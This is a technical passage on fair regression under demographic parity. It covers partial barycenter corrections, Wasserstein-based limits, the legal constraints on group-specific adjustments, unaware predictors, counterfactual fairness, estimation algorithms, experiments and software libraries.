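Exact parity is the most expensive point on a continuous scale. To reduce disparity without removing it, move each prediction a fraction $t$ of the way from its base value to its fair value:

$$g_t(x,s) = (1-t)\,f^*(x,s) + t\,g^*(x,s).$$

Each prediction changes by $t$ times the full correction, so mean squared error increases by $t^2$ times as much as it would under full parity. The gap between groups at every rank shrinks to $1-t$ times its original size, and so do the Wasserstein distances between their prediction distributions.

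For example, suppose two groups of equal size have prediction distributions with the same shape but means of 40 and 50. The squared Wasserstein distance between them is 100, so full parity adds ¼ × 100 = 25 to the mean squared error. Moving the predictions only halfway to parity changes each one by 2.5, which halves the disparity and adds 6.25 to the error.

| Fraction moved | Group means | Gap | Added mean squared error |
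|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 and 50 | 10 | 0 |
| ¼ | 41.25 and 48.75 | 7.5 | 1.56 |
| ½ | 42.5 and 47.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| ¾ | 43.75 and 46.25 | 2.5 | 14.06 |
| 1 | 45 and 45 | 0 | 25 |

Removing the first quarter of the gap increases the prediction error by 1.56, while removing the last quarter increases it by 10.94. An employer who can tolerate a small disparity therefore avoids much of the loss in accuracy.

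No other predictor achieves the same disparity with less added error. To see why, let $\mathcal{U}(g)$ be the barycenter's weighted sum of squared distances for the predictions of $g$. This is Chzhen and Schreuder's measure of unfairness, and for $f^*$ it equals the cost of parity. One way to bring the groups together is to change $f^*$ into $g$ and then move the predictions of $g$ to their own barycenter. This can't be shorter than the direct route from $f^*$ to its barycenter, so by the triangle inequality

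$$\sqrt{\mathcal{U}(f^*)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}(f^*-g)^2} + \sqrt{\mathcal{U}(g)}.$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 5. The halfway correction has a root-mean-square change of 2.5 and a remaining disparity of 2.5, which add up to 5. The same equality holds for every $t$, so each partial correction makes the smallest root-mean-square change possible for its level of disparity. The argument uses only distances and a barycenter, so it also works for vector predictions.

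The Pareto frontier is the set of best compromises between two aims. Xu and Strohmer measure disparity by the average Wasserstein distance between pairs of groups, and they also find that the best compromises lie on the path from each group's distribution to the barycenter. They describe the frontier as linear, which is true when the loss is the root-mean-square change from the base predictor, as in the inequality above. If the loss is instead the added mean squared error, the same frontier is a parabola.

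Chzhen and Schreuder label the points on this path by $\alpha$, the fraction of the squared unfairness that remains. Since $\alpha = (1-t)^2$, the predictor for a given $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{\alpha}\,f^* + (1-\sqrt{\alpha})\,g^*$. The value they highlight, $\alpha = ½$, adds only about 8.6% as much squared error as full parity does. It halves the squared disparity, but the gap itself falls by just 29%, from 10 to about 7.1 in the example. Halving the gap requires $\alpha = ¼$ and adds 25% as much squared error as full parity. All these predictors preserve rank within each group and leave the population's average prediction unchanged.

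Halving the gap in predictions does not halve the gap in decisions. If the two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5, a cut-off of 45 accepts 16% of one group and 84% of the other. After the halfway correction, it accepts 31% and 69%. With a standard deviation of 1, the halfway correction still leaves acceptance rates of about 1% and 99%, because the two groups hardly overlap. An employer who will apply a cut-off should therefore choose $t$ by looking at acceptance rates. The Wasserstein distance is more informative when people receive the prediction itself, such as a salary or a premium, because it doubles when all predictions double, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance stays the same.

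### Limits in absolute terms

A relative target such as $\alpha = 1/4$ sets no absolute limit on the remaining disparity. If the base gap is 100, it leaves a gap of 50. A weighted average across groups can also understate the disparity affecting a small minority. A gap of 20,000 for a minority of 5% gives the same value of $\mathcal{U}$ as a gap of about 8,700 between equal-sized groups.

Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by requiring every pair of groups to be within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of each other. They considered three distances. On the line, $W_1$ is the average gap between people at the same rank, $W_2$ is the root-mean-square gap, and $W_\infty$ is the largest gap at any rank.

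With two groups and squared error, the best correction leaves the weighted average at each rank unchanged and shrinks only the gap. If $\Delta^*(u)$ is the original gap at rank $u$ and $\Delta(u)$ is the new one, the added mean squared error is $p_1p_2$ times the average of $(\Delta^*-\Delta)^2$. The problem is therefore to find the closest gap function that meets the limit, and each distance gives a simple rule:

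- For $W_1$, subtract the same amount from the size of every gap, and set gaps smaller than that amount to zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
- For $W_2$, multiply every gap by the same factor. This is the partial correction with $t = 1 - \epsilon/W_2(\mu_1,\mu_2)$.
- For $W_\infty$, cut every gap larger than $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon$ and leave the others alone. This is clipping.

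The two groups of three people from the first section show the difference. One group had salaries of 30, 40 and 50 thousand and the other had salaries of 40, 60 and 80 thousand, so the gaps by rank are 10, 20 and 30. With a limit of 10 in each case, the results are as follows.

| Distance limited to 10 | Remaining gaps | First group | Second group | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
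| $W_1$ | 0, 10, 20 | 35, 45, 55 | 35, 55, 75 | 25 |
| $W_2$ | 4.6, 9.3, 13.9 | 32.7, 45.4, 58.1 | 37.3, 54.6, 71.9 | 34 |
| $W_\infty$ | 10, 10, 10 | 30, 45, 60 | 40, 55, 70 | 42 |

Full parity would add 117. A limit of the same size is stricter for $W_\infty$ than for $W_1$, which partly explains why the amount added rises. The limits also differ in whom they help. The $W_1$ limit removes the gap for the lowest-paid pair but leaves the highest-paid pair 20 apart. The $W_\infty$ limit leaves the lowest-paid pair's gap unchanged but guarantees that no gap exceeds 10. A regulator who objects to any large individual gap would prefer $W_\infty$, and one who wants most people to have no gap would prefer $W_1$.

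With more than two groups, the $W_\infty$ rule is still fairly simple. At each rank, the analyst chooses the best interval of width $\epsilon$, moves any group's prediction outside it to the nearest end, and then sorts each group's results. The $W_1$ and $W_2$ limits apply to an average over all ranks, so enforcing them generally requires numerical optimisation. A cautious shortcut is to keep each group within $\epsilon/2$ of the barycenter, which guarantees any two groups are within $\epsilon$ of each other.

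### What the law says about using group membership

All these corrections give different predictions to people who differ only in their group. In the example with means of 40 and 50, full parity adds 5 to every prediction in one group and subtracts 5 from every prediction in the other. Two candidates from different groups with the same CV and base prediction of 45 therefore end up with 50 and 40. This is not specific to the barycenter. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that the best decision rule under parity generally uses the sensitive attribute both to estimate probabilities and to set thresholds.

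American law calls this use of group membership disparate treatment. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), which Congress added in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was targeting "race-norming", which the US Employment Service practised in the 1980s when it reported applicants' results on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. The barycenter correction also starts by finding a person's rank within their group, and then converts that rank to a common scale. An employer who applied it to test scores by race or sex would be doing what the statute prohibits. A partial correction would not avoid the problem, because it also adjusts scores by group.

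It is less clear whether a predicted salary or an automated CV score counts as an employment-related test. Even if it does not, the general ban on treating employees differently by race or sex still applies. American law also restricts disparate impact, as in *Griggs*, so an employer can risk liability both for treating groups differently and for using a procedure that disadvantages one of them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had scored much higher than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that the city could not do this without strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Private lawsuits remained possible, because an order cannot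 repeal the employment statute.

Charpentier and colleagues quote two Supreme Court justices who disagreed about whether group membership may be used. Harry Blackmun wrote in 1978 that "in order to treat some persons equally, we must treat them differently". John Roberts wrote in 2007 that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race.

European insurance law raises a similar difficulty. Charpentier and colleagues cite the European Union's 2004 directive on goods and services as an example of regulation that calls for mitigation. Under the directive, using sex as a factor must not lead to differences in individuals' premiums, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption for differences that insurers could justify statistically. The barycenter gives men and women the same distribution of premiums, so it appears to satisfy demographic parity but break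 the directive's rule, because a man and a woman with otherwise identical files pay different amounts.

Anyone who plans to use a group-specific correction therefore needs legal advice for the particular country and use. Often the correction is impossible anyway because nobody has recorded the applicant's group.

### Prediction without group membership

A predictor $f(x)$ that takes only the features as input gives applicants with identical CVs the same prediction. It can still satisfy parity if its designer has group data to build it with. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, found the most accurate predictor of this kind that satisfies parity for two groups.

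Their base predictor is $\eta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x]$, the best prediction from the features alone. They measure how strongly the features point to one group or the other by

$$\Delta(x) \;\propto\; \frac{P(S=1\mid X=x)}{p_1} - \frac{P(S=2\mid X=x)}{p_2}.$$

A profile that is equally common in both groups has $\Delta = 0$. It contributes equally to both groups' distributions, whatever its prediction, so it has no effect on parity and keeps its base prediction. Parity depends only on the other profiles, each weighted by how much more common it is in one group than in the other. With these weights, the predictions for profiles more common in group 1 must have the same distribution as the predictions for profiles more common in group 2.

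This is again a barycenter problem with two distributions, but the cost of changing a prediction from $\eta(x)$ to $y$ is now

$$\frac{(\eta(x)-y)^2}{|\Delta(x)|}.$$

Dividing by $|\Delta|$ gives less weight to changes in predictions for people whose features reveal their group, because those changes improve parity more. The solution exists and is unique if the pairs $(\eta,\Delta)$ have a density, but it has no general formula like the one for predictors with access to the group. It depends on both $\eta(x)$ and $\Delta(x)$, so in effect each person's prediction is corrected according to a guess of their group based on their features.

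For example, suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of group 1 but only 20% of group 2 have profile A, with an expected salary of about 40. Everyone else has profile B, with an expected salary of about 50. Salaries depend only on the features, and small differences between CVs rank people within each profile. If the predictor can't use group membership, parity requires both profiles to have the same distribution of predictions, so the best prediction is about 45 for everyone.

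| | Base prediction | Fair prediction using group | Fair prediction without group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, profile A | 40 | 40 for the lowest quarter, 45 for the rest | 45 |
| Group 1, profile B | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Group 2, profile A | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Group 2, profile B | 50 | 45 for the lowest three quarters, 50 for the rest | 45 |

Parity adds 15 to the mean squared error when the predictor can use group membership and 25 when it cannot. Members of group 1 with profile B lose most from the lack of access. They belong to the lower-paid group, but their features resemble those of the higher-paid group, so they take a cut of 5 that the group-specific correction would not have imposed. Chzhen and Schreuder described this harm in 2020 for a family of predictors that satisfy parity without using group membership. They concluded that such predictors are unsuitable for real use despite their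 formal fairness. They left open whether a more accurate predictor of this kind exists, which Divol and Gaucher's theorem answers.

The correction can also reverse the ranking of people within a group. Suppose base predictions run from 39 to 41 for profile A and from 49 to 51 for profile B, and the correction adds 5 to the first set and subtracts 5 from the second. A member of group 1 with profile A can then go from 41 to 46 while another with profile B goes from 49 to 44, so the better-qualified one now has the lower predicted salary. Divol and Gaucher proved that if the base predictor violates parity and no profile identifies a person's group with certainty, every predictor that satisfies parity without using the group changes the order of some people within a group. If the features do identify the group with certainty, banning the group as an input has no effect, because the group can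 be computed from the features.

A lender that cannot use group membership may also need separate decision rules for different thresholds. Gaucher and colleagues showed that when the lender can use group membership, one fair score works for every threshold. Without it, one score is enough only if the best fair decisions are nested, which means that an applicant rejected under a lenient threshold is never accepted under a stricter one. Divol and Gaucher give examples in which nesting fails, so the fair score does not give the best fair decisions for at least one threshold.

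So banning group membership as an input makes predictions that satisfy parity less accurate and more arbitrary for individuals. An employer who cannot lawfully use the attribute may reasonably prefer a partial reduction in disparity, or a different requirement, to exact parity.

### Parity among people with the same ability

Demographic parity compares whole groups. A different requirement is that predictions for people of equal ability, or in the same job, should have the same distribution in every group. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) derive this requirement from a causal definition of fairness in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*.

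Their example is a student with an underlying ability $V$, which is independent of group. Ability and group influence the student's homework and class participation, which in turn influence the grade. Counterfactual fairness asks what the prediction would have been if the student had belonged to another group. An analyst infers the student's ability from the features, changes the group, draws new features typical of that ability in the new group, and predicts again. The prediction is fair if changing the group leaves its distribution the same. Generali Lince and colleagues proved that, under their causal model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same $V$.

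The solution is therefore a separate barycenter for each level of ability. Writing $F_{v,s}$ for the cumulative distribution of base predictions in group $s$ at ability $v$,

$$g(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, F_{v,s'}^{-1}\big(F_{v,s}(f^*(x,s))\big).$$

The correction finds a student's rank among students of the same group and ability, then averages the predictions at that rank across groups. Partial corrections use the same weights as before, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $1-\sqrt{\alpha}$. The formula uses the sensitive attribute, so the legal difficulties remain.

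Since ability has the same distribution in every group, parity at each level of ability implies parity overall. The reverse is false, as a synthetic experiment shows with an extreme example. Ability is uniform between 0 and 1. It raises the outcome in one group and lowers it by the same amount in the other, with noise in both groups. Ordinary parity subtracts one half from every prediction in the first group and adds one half in the second, which adds 0.25 to the mean squared error. The most able members of the first group then average about 0.5, and those of the second about −0.5. Parity at each level of ability removes this difference but adds 0.33 to the mean squared error. The measured errors fit this calculation, and ordinary parity left a quarter of the original squared disparity between people of equal ability.

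The comparison changes if the variable is related to group. In the example with profiles A and B, people with the same profile already have the same predictions in both groups, so parity within profiles requires no correction. The average predictions stay at 42 in group 1 and 48 in group 2. If the profiles are occupations, leaving this gap is right only if the difference in occupations between the groups is not itself part of the unfairness to be corrected. Choosing what to condition on therefore means deciding which differences between groups are acceptable.

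Results on American law students show how much the effect of the correction depends on how ability is estimated. The data cover more than 21,000 students at 163 schools, and the model predicts first-year grades from race, admission test score and undergraduate grades. Generali Lince and colleagues estimated ability in two ways and compared Black and white students. With an estimate from a causal model, their correction raised the root-mean-square error by 5.4% and removed about 99% of the squared disparity at equal ability and nearly all of the overall disparity. With an estimate from a neural network, the error rose by only 0.2%, but 20% of the disparity at equal ability and 77% of the overall disparity remained.

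The authors present the second result as a sign that their method is stable. But if estimated ability were independent of race, removing most of the disparity at equal ability should also have removed most of the overall disparity. The neural network's estimate probably carries information about race, and the correction then treats the associated differences in grades as legitimate. Without an independent measure of ability, an analyst can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

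The conditional requirement also needs more data. Ability is continuous, so the method divides it into intervals, and each interval must contain enough people from every group. People in a narrower interval are more alike, but there are fewer of them to compare. With the best width, the guaranteed upper bound on unfairness shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many people. A matching lower bound shows that no other method can estimate the best predictor at a faster rate under the same assumptions.

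## Computing the fair prediction when the output is a single number

When each prediction is one number, finding the barycenter takes no optimisation, because it is the weighted average of the groups' predictions at each rank. To correct a prediction, find the person's rank within their own group, look up the prediction at that rank in every group, and average these with the population shares as weights:

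$$g^*(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, F_{s'}^{-1}\big(F_s(f^*(x,s))\big).$$

Here $F_s$ turns a base prediction into a rank, the fraction of group $s$ with the same or a lower prediction. The quantile function $F_{s'}^{-1}$ turns a rank into the prediction at that rank in group $s'$.

Suppose the base predictions are 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand in group 1, and 40, 60, 70 and 90 thousand in group 2.

| Rank within group | Group 1 | Group 2 | Fair prediction, weights ½ and ½ | Fair prediction, weights ¼ and ¾ |
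|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 40 | 35 | 37.5 |
| Second | 40 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Third | 50 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Highest | 60 | 90 | 75 | 82.5 |

The gaps between the groups are 10, 20, 20 and 30, and the average of their squares is 450. With equal weights, parity therefore increases the mean squared error by ½ × ½ × 450 = 112.5. If group 2 makes up three quarters of the population, the increase is ¼ × ¾ × 450 = 84.375.

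Shifting the predictions to equalize the group means does not achieve parity. With equal weights, adding 10 to everyone in group 1 and subtracting 10 from everyone in group 2 gives both groups a mean of 55. But group 1 then has predictions of 40, 50, 60 and 70, while group 2 has 30, 50, 60 and 80. An employer with a cut-off of 75 would accept a quarter of group 2 and nobody from group 1. The shift adds 100 to the mean squared error, which is most of the increase that parity would require.

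### The algorithm

In practice, the distributions have to be estimated from a sample. Chzhen and colleagues need only unlabelled data for this, meaning people whose features and group are known but whose outcomes may not be. An employer can use past applicants without knowing what they went on to earn. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split each group's unlabelled sample into two halves, and compute the base prediction for everyone.
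2. Add a small random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ to each prediction to break ties, and sort each half.
3. For a new person, add the same kind of noise to their base prediction and find its position in the second half of their own group's sample.
4. Read off the prediction at the same relative position in the first half of every group's sample, and average these using the groups' estimated shares.

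For example, if someone ranks 300th in a half-sample of 1,000, the algorithm looks up the 150th person in the other group's half-sample of 500. Splitting the sample makes the ranks independent of the values looked up, which simplifies the proofs but leaves only half the data for each task. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a very small $\sigma$, such as $10^{-5}$.

Sorting the predictions for a group of $N_s$ people takes time proportional to $N_s \log N_s$ and is needed only once. After that, finding a position among a million sorted predictions takes about 20 comparisons.

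### Guarantees for parity and accuracy

The algorithm uses the same lookup table for every group to turn a person's rank into a prediction. Errors in the base predictor, the group shares or the looked-up values therefore affect people at the same rank equally. Only errors in the ranks can break parity, so the guarantee holds for any base predictor.

If there are no ties, a new person is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ possible positions among $n$ people from the same group. So when two groups' samples are the same size, a random member of either group has exactly the same chance of getting a corrected prediction below any given value. When the sizes differ, Chzhen and colleagues show that the chances differ by at most $2/(N+2)$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller sample. This bound is about 0.002 when $N$ is 1,000.

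These chances are averages over all the samples the employer might have drawn. But the employer draws one sample and uses it for everybody, so the earlier bound of $6/\sqrt{N+1}$ on the expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is more relevant. This bound is loose, because for two large samples of equal size $N$ the expected distance is only about $1.7/\sqrt{N}$. For 10,000 people, the expected distance is about 0.017 and the bound is 0.06. For two groups of 310 people, the expected distance is about 0.10 and the bound is 0.34.

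Accuracy depends on the base predictor as well. If $\hat g$ is the estimated fair prediction, the error bound mentioned earlier is, in full,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|g^*-\hat g| \;\le\; C \max\left\{ b_n^{-1/2},\; \sum_s p_s N_s^{-1/2},\; \sqrt{K/N} \right\}.$$

The first term is the typical error of a base predictor trained on $n$ people with known outcomes. The second comes from estimating the distributions, and the third from estimating the shares of $K$ groups in a sample of $N$ people. Besides the limits on the density of the base predictions, the proof assumes that the noise $\sigma$ is at most of the order of the other errors. It also assumes that, for almost every person, the probability that the base predictor is off by more than $\delta$ is at most of the order of $\exp(-c\,b_n\delta^2)$ for some constant $c$.

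With two groups and a random sample of 100,000 unlabelled people, the last two terms are at most about 0.0045. The base predictor will usually be the main source of error, and more unlabelled data cannot improve it.

*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) proves that building parity into the training cannot make the worst-case error shrink faster with more data than correcting an ordinary predictor afterwards, provided that the transport maps are easier to estimate than the conditional mean. The theorem assumes that the analyst has no prior knowledge of how the groups differ, and that the maps never stretch or compress differences between predictions by more than a fixed factor. Under these conditions, an analyst can train the best ordinary predictor available and then correct it.

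Fukuchi's bound on the error adds up the groups' ordinary prediction errors, each multiplied by the group's weight in the barycenter. Like any overall error rate, it can therefore be low even when predictions for a small minority are poor.

### Experiments

Chzhen and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2020 on five data sets. The first was the data on crime in American communities. The other four contained the grades of 20,649 law students, of young Americans in a national survey, of 649 Portuguese secondary-school students (final grades only) and of 5,000 students at an unnamed university. The sensitive attribute was race in the first three data sets and gender in the last two. They trained on 70% of each data set, tested on the remaining 30%, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

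They corrected three base predictors: a linear model, a kernel method and a random forest of 1,000 trees. The competing methods build parity into training. For the random forest, these were Raff and colleagues' method, which changes how the trees grow, and Agarwal, Dudík and Wu's method, which turns fair regression into a series of ordinary prediction problems. The table gives the mean squared error, followed by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

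| Data | Forest alone | Raff | Agarwal | Barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.030, 0.21 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 |
| Law students | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.058, 0.06 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 |
| Youth survey | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.066, 0.08 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| Portuguese students | 3.59, 0.45 | 4.28, 0.09 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 |
| University | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.38, 0.02 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

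Across the three base predictors and five data sets, the barycenter had the lowest disparity in all 15 cases and the highest error in 14. With the random forest, it had about 12% more error and 53% less disparity on average than Agarwal's method. This does not show which method is better, because the two reached different levels of disparity, and removing the last part of a disparity increases error the most. A better test would compare Agarwal's method with a partial barycenter correction at the same disparity.

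The error for law students looks too high. The forest's grade predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two groups' predictions was only 0.11. For parity to add 0.018 to the error, the predictions for some people at the same rank in the two groups would have to differ by about two thirds of the scale. Part of the increase may come from the tuning, which allowed up to 10% more error to reduce disparity. The forest's errors may explain the rest, since the theorem assumes a perfect base predictor.

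Later tests under harder conditions were less favourable. Zuo, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD*, compared the barycenter correction with their own method, which edits the weights of a neural network. They assumed that a person's group is unknown at prediction time, so the barycenter correction needed a second model to predict it. On a version of the law-school data with undergraduate grades as the outcome, the correction reduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from 0.38 to 0.27 and raised the error from 0.055 to 0.061. Their own method reached a distance of 0.24, with an error of 0.088.

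On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the barycenter correction failed. The distance rose from 0.26 to 0.27 and the error from 0.185 to 0.403. Wrong guesses about people's groups lead to the wrong transport map, which can explain the lack of parity. They do not easily explain the error, since predicting one half for everybody gives an error of only 0.25 when the outcome is yes or no. In the same test, a similar correction from *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024), which first sorts the predictions into bins, reached a distance of 0.16 with an error of 0.227. Zuo and colleagues' printed formula for the barycenter correction omits the term for the person's own group. If their code omits it too, we can conclude little about the barycenter from this result.

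If the group is unknown at prediction time, a method designed for that case is safer. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) restricts predictions to a grid, such as whole thousands. Parity then becomes a finite list of equations, which require each grid value to be predicted equally often in every group. The algorithm learns a penalty for each grid value and group. For a new person, it combines the penalties according to how likely the person is to belong to each group, then chooses a grid value at random, strongly favouring values that have a low combined penalty and are close to the base prediction. It learns the penalties from a stream of unlabelled examples, and after $T$ examples the remaining disparity and the extra error are of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The method needs good estimates of both the outcome and the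 group probabilities.

### Several sensitive attributes

An employer may want parity for both sex and race. The same formula achieves this if the employer treats each combination of sex and race as a separate group, but the groups quickly become small.

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, correct predictions for one sensitive attribute at a time. They prove that the order does not matter and that the result is the same as correcting for all attributes at once, with one group for each combination. The proof relies on being able to compute an average in stages. At each rank, one can average men's and women's predictions within each race, weighted by their shares of that race, and then average the results across races. Starting with race gives the same answer. This works only in one dimension, because in higher dimensions a barycenter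 of barycenters is generally not the overall barycenter.

However, the formula they give for each step differs from the one in the proof. It ranks a man among all men instead of among men of his own race, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. For example, suppose the four groups formed by sex and race are the same size, and the base predictions within each group are close to the values in the first row.

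| | Men, race A | Men, race B | Women, race A | Women, race B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prediction | 60 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| One group per combination | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| In stages, as in the proof, either order | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Single-attribute formula, race first | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Single-attribute formula, sex first | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Race A ranks above race B among men but below it among women. Correcting for sex first therefore matches men of race A with women of race B, and both get 50. The other two combinations get 40. Men and women now have the same distribution of predictions, and so do the two races, so correcting for race next changes nothing. But men of race A still get 10 more than women of race A, which is an example of the fairness gerrymandering described earlier.

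The single-attribute formula does give the right answer if the attributes are independent and each only shifts the predictions by a fixed amount. The synthetic data that Hu and colleagues describe are of this kind, so they can't reveal the problem. Their measure of unfairness can't reveal it either, because it calculates the disparity for each attribute separately and then adds the disparities together.

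With that limitation, the method worked well on census data for 600,041 people in ten American states. Correcting for gender and race in predictions of log income reduced the summed disparity from 0.378 to 0.019 and raised the mean squared error from 0.547 to 0.596. Hu and colleagues also predicted whether income exceeds $50,000. On that task, the correction took about 11 seconds and left a disparity of 0.009, while a method from the Fairlearn library took 355 seconds and left a disparity of 0.207.

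An employer who wants parity for every combination should therefore define one group per combination, or correct in stages within each level of the other attributes. Both methods require enough people in every combination, whereas the single-attribute formula needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee.

The order also matters to an employer who introduces the corrections over several years. In the census data, correcting for race alone lowered the predicted incomes of women outside the racial minority, and only the later correction for gender raised them. Hu and colleagues found that adding a partial correction for gender at the first step kept women's average predicted income constant.

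### Small groups, ties and shifted populations

Ranks are imprecise when the sample is small. If a group's half-sample has only 20 people, everyone in the group who scores above all 20 gets the same top prediction. Sorting the predictions into bins reduces the noise but loses detail. Xian and colleagues show that with $k$ bins, the error in a group's estimated distribution is of the order of $\sqrt{k/(nw)}$, where $n$ is the total sample size and $w$ is the group's share of it. A group one tenth the size must therefore use one tenth as many bins to get the same precision. In their experiments, fewer bins always improved parity and increased the prediction error.

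Xian and colleagues also add random noise to the count in each bin, so that nobody can infer from the result whether a particular person was in the data. The resulting error is proportional to $1/(nw)$, so it grows faster than the sampling error as a group gets smaller. This privacy protection therefore makes parity hardest to achieve for small minorities.

Another option is to assume that the base predictions in each group roughly follow a bell curve. The correction then needs only each group's mean $m_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$. It replaces a prediction $f$ from group $s$ with $\bar m + (\bar\sigma/\sigma_s)(f-m_s)$, where $\bar m$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the weighted averages across groups. In the four-person example with equal weights, this gives 35.4, 48.5, 61.5 and 74.6 in group 1, and 34.7, 50.9, 59.1 and 75.3 in group 2. The exact answer is 35, 50, 60 and 75 in both groups.

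Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, study fair predictions whose common distribution must belong to a chosen family, such as bell curves. They prove that the added mean squared error is at most twice the sum of the error added by parity alone and the squared distance from the barycenter to the nearest member of the family. For single-number predictions, the added error equals that sum, because the barycenter is the weighted average at every rank. An analyst can therefore measure how much error the assumption adds by comparing the chosen distribution with the barycenter.

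If many people have the same base prediction, as with a decision tree, the tiny noise that breaks ties acts as the random choice discussed earlier, and these people's corrected predictions can differ by thousands. An employer should at least store each person's random number, so that the same application always gets the same prediction. Giving tied people the average of their corrected predictions treats them equally, but parity then no longer holds exactly.

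The guarantees also assume that the unlabelled sample comes from the population the employer will score. Suppose the employer built the lookup table from the four-person example with equal weights, and next year's applicants from group 1 have base predictions of 40, 50, 60 and 70, 10 higher than before. The old table gives them 50, 60, 75 and 75, while group 2 still gets 35, 50, 60 and 75. The correction now favours group 1, the group it was meant to help, whose average prediction is 10 higher than group 2's.

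The employer can fix this by rebuilding the table from recent applicants, which is easy because it requires no outcome data. The sample should consist of applicants, not employees, because hiring may have selected differently from each group. The employer also needs a new table whenever the base predictor changes. A change in the groups' shares is less serious, because the wrong weights reduce accuracy but don't affect parity.

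### Software

At least two Python libraries implement the correction. A group that includes Hu, Ratz and Charpentier started one of them, EquiPy, in 2023. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) describes two classes, `FairWasserstein` for one attribute and `MultiWasserstein` for several. The `fit` method takes base predictions and group membership from a calibration sample, and `transform` corrects new predictions. Neither method requires outcomes or access to the model, so the predictions can come from software in any language. The optional `epsilon` setting gives a partial correction.

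The calibration sample should not include the model's training data. A flexible model fits its training data more closely than new data, so its predictions on the two may have different distributions.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues give the single-attribute formula for `MultiWasserstein`. To get parity for every combination of attributes, it is safer to code each combination as a value of one attribute and use `FairWasserstein`.

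Their printed example for `FairWasserstein` also shows that the package interpolates between sample values when it looks up a rank. In the four-person example, a new member of group 1 with a base prediction of 32 would get about 46 with interpolation, but 35 under the rule in Chzhen's algorithm. The difference is large in tiny samples like this one, but negligible with thousands of people in each group.

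The other library is from Holistic AI. Its documentation describes *holisticai.bias.mitigation.WassersteinBarycenter* as a class for single-number predictions and two groups, also with `fit` and `transform` methods. The documentation also describes `fit` as computing parameters for "calibrated equalized odds", a different fairness requirement. This description is probably left over from another class, but users should check the output on a small example first.

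## Exact computation when predictions or features are vectors

Sorting is enough when a model predicts one number per person, but many models predict several. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a college that predicts each applicant's chances of accepting an offer, needing financial aid, completing the degree and finding a job. A program that assigns CVs to occupations computes a probability for every occupation. An image model may represent a face as 128 numbers for other programs to use. Repairing data before training also involves vectors, because each person has many features.

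The theorem about the most accurate fair prediction still holds for vectors, but the barycenter is harder to compute. Exact methods exist for two groups in any dimension, for several groups in very few dimensions, and for assigning people to a fixed list of classes.

### Correcting outputs or correcting features

Correcting a model's outputs is usually simpler than correcting its inputs, because a model has fewer outputs than inputs and the barycenter then minimises the prediction error itself. Xu and Strohmer object that this ties the correction to one model. An analyst who compares ten models needs ten corrections, and each person's group membership has to stay in the data until the last step. If a second organisation combines the corrected predictions with other data, it has to correct its own model too, which requires the group membership that the first organisation wanted to protect.

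A data owner can instead repair the features once, delete the sensitive attribute and pass on the result. The owner still has to know the group of each new person whose features need repair. If the repaired features have the same distribution in every group, the predictions of any model that uses only those features do too. A model that also receives the group can still learn the disparity from the outcomes in the training data, so Xu and Strohmer adjust those outcomes as well.

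The guarantee on accuracy is weaker for features. Del Barrio and colleagues proved that repair raises the lowest achievable classification error by at most a constant times the root-mean-square distance the features move. The constant depends on how steeply the probability of the outcome changes with the features. The barycenter minimises this bound, but it can still be far from minimising the error itself.

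For example, suppose two groups are equally large. Half of group 1 has the features (0, 0) and half has (1, 2), while group 2 is split between (0, 2) and (1, 0). The outcome equals the first feature. Across groups, people with the same second feature are 1 apart and people with the same first feature are 2 apart, so the barycenter matches people by the second feature. Everyone's first feature becomes ½, and the repaired data contain no information about the outcome. If the analyst records the second feature in units four times as large, the barycenter matches people by the first feature instead and leaves that feature unchanged. Analysts should therefore scale features by how much they matter for the outcome before repairing them jointly.

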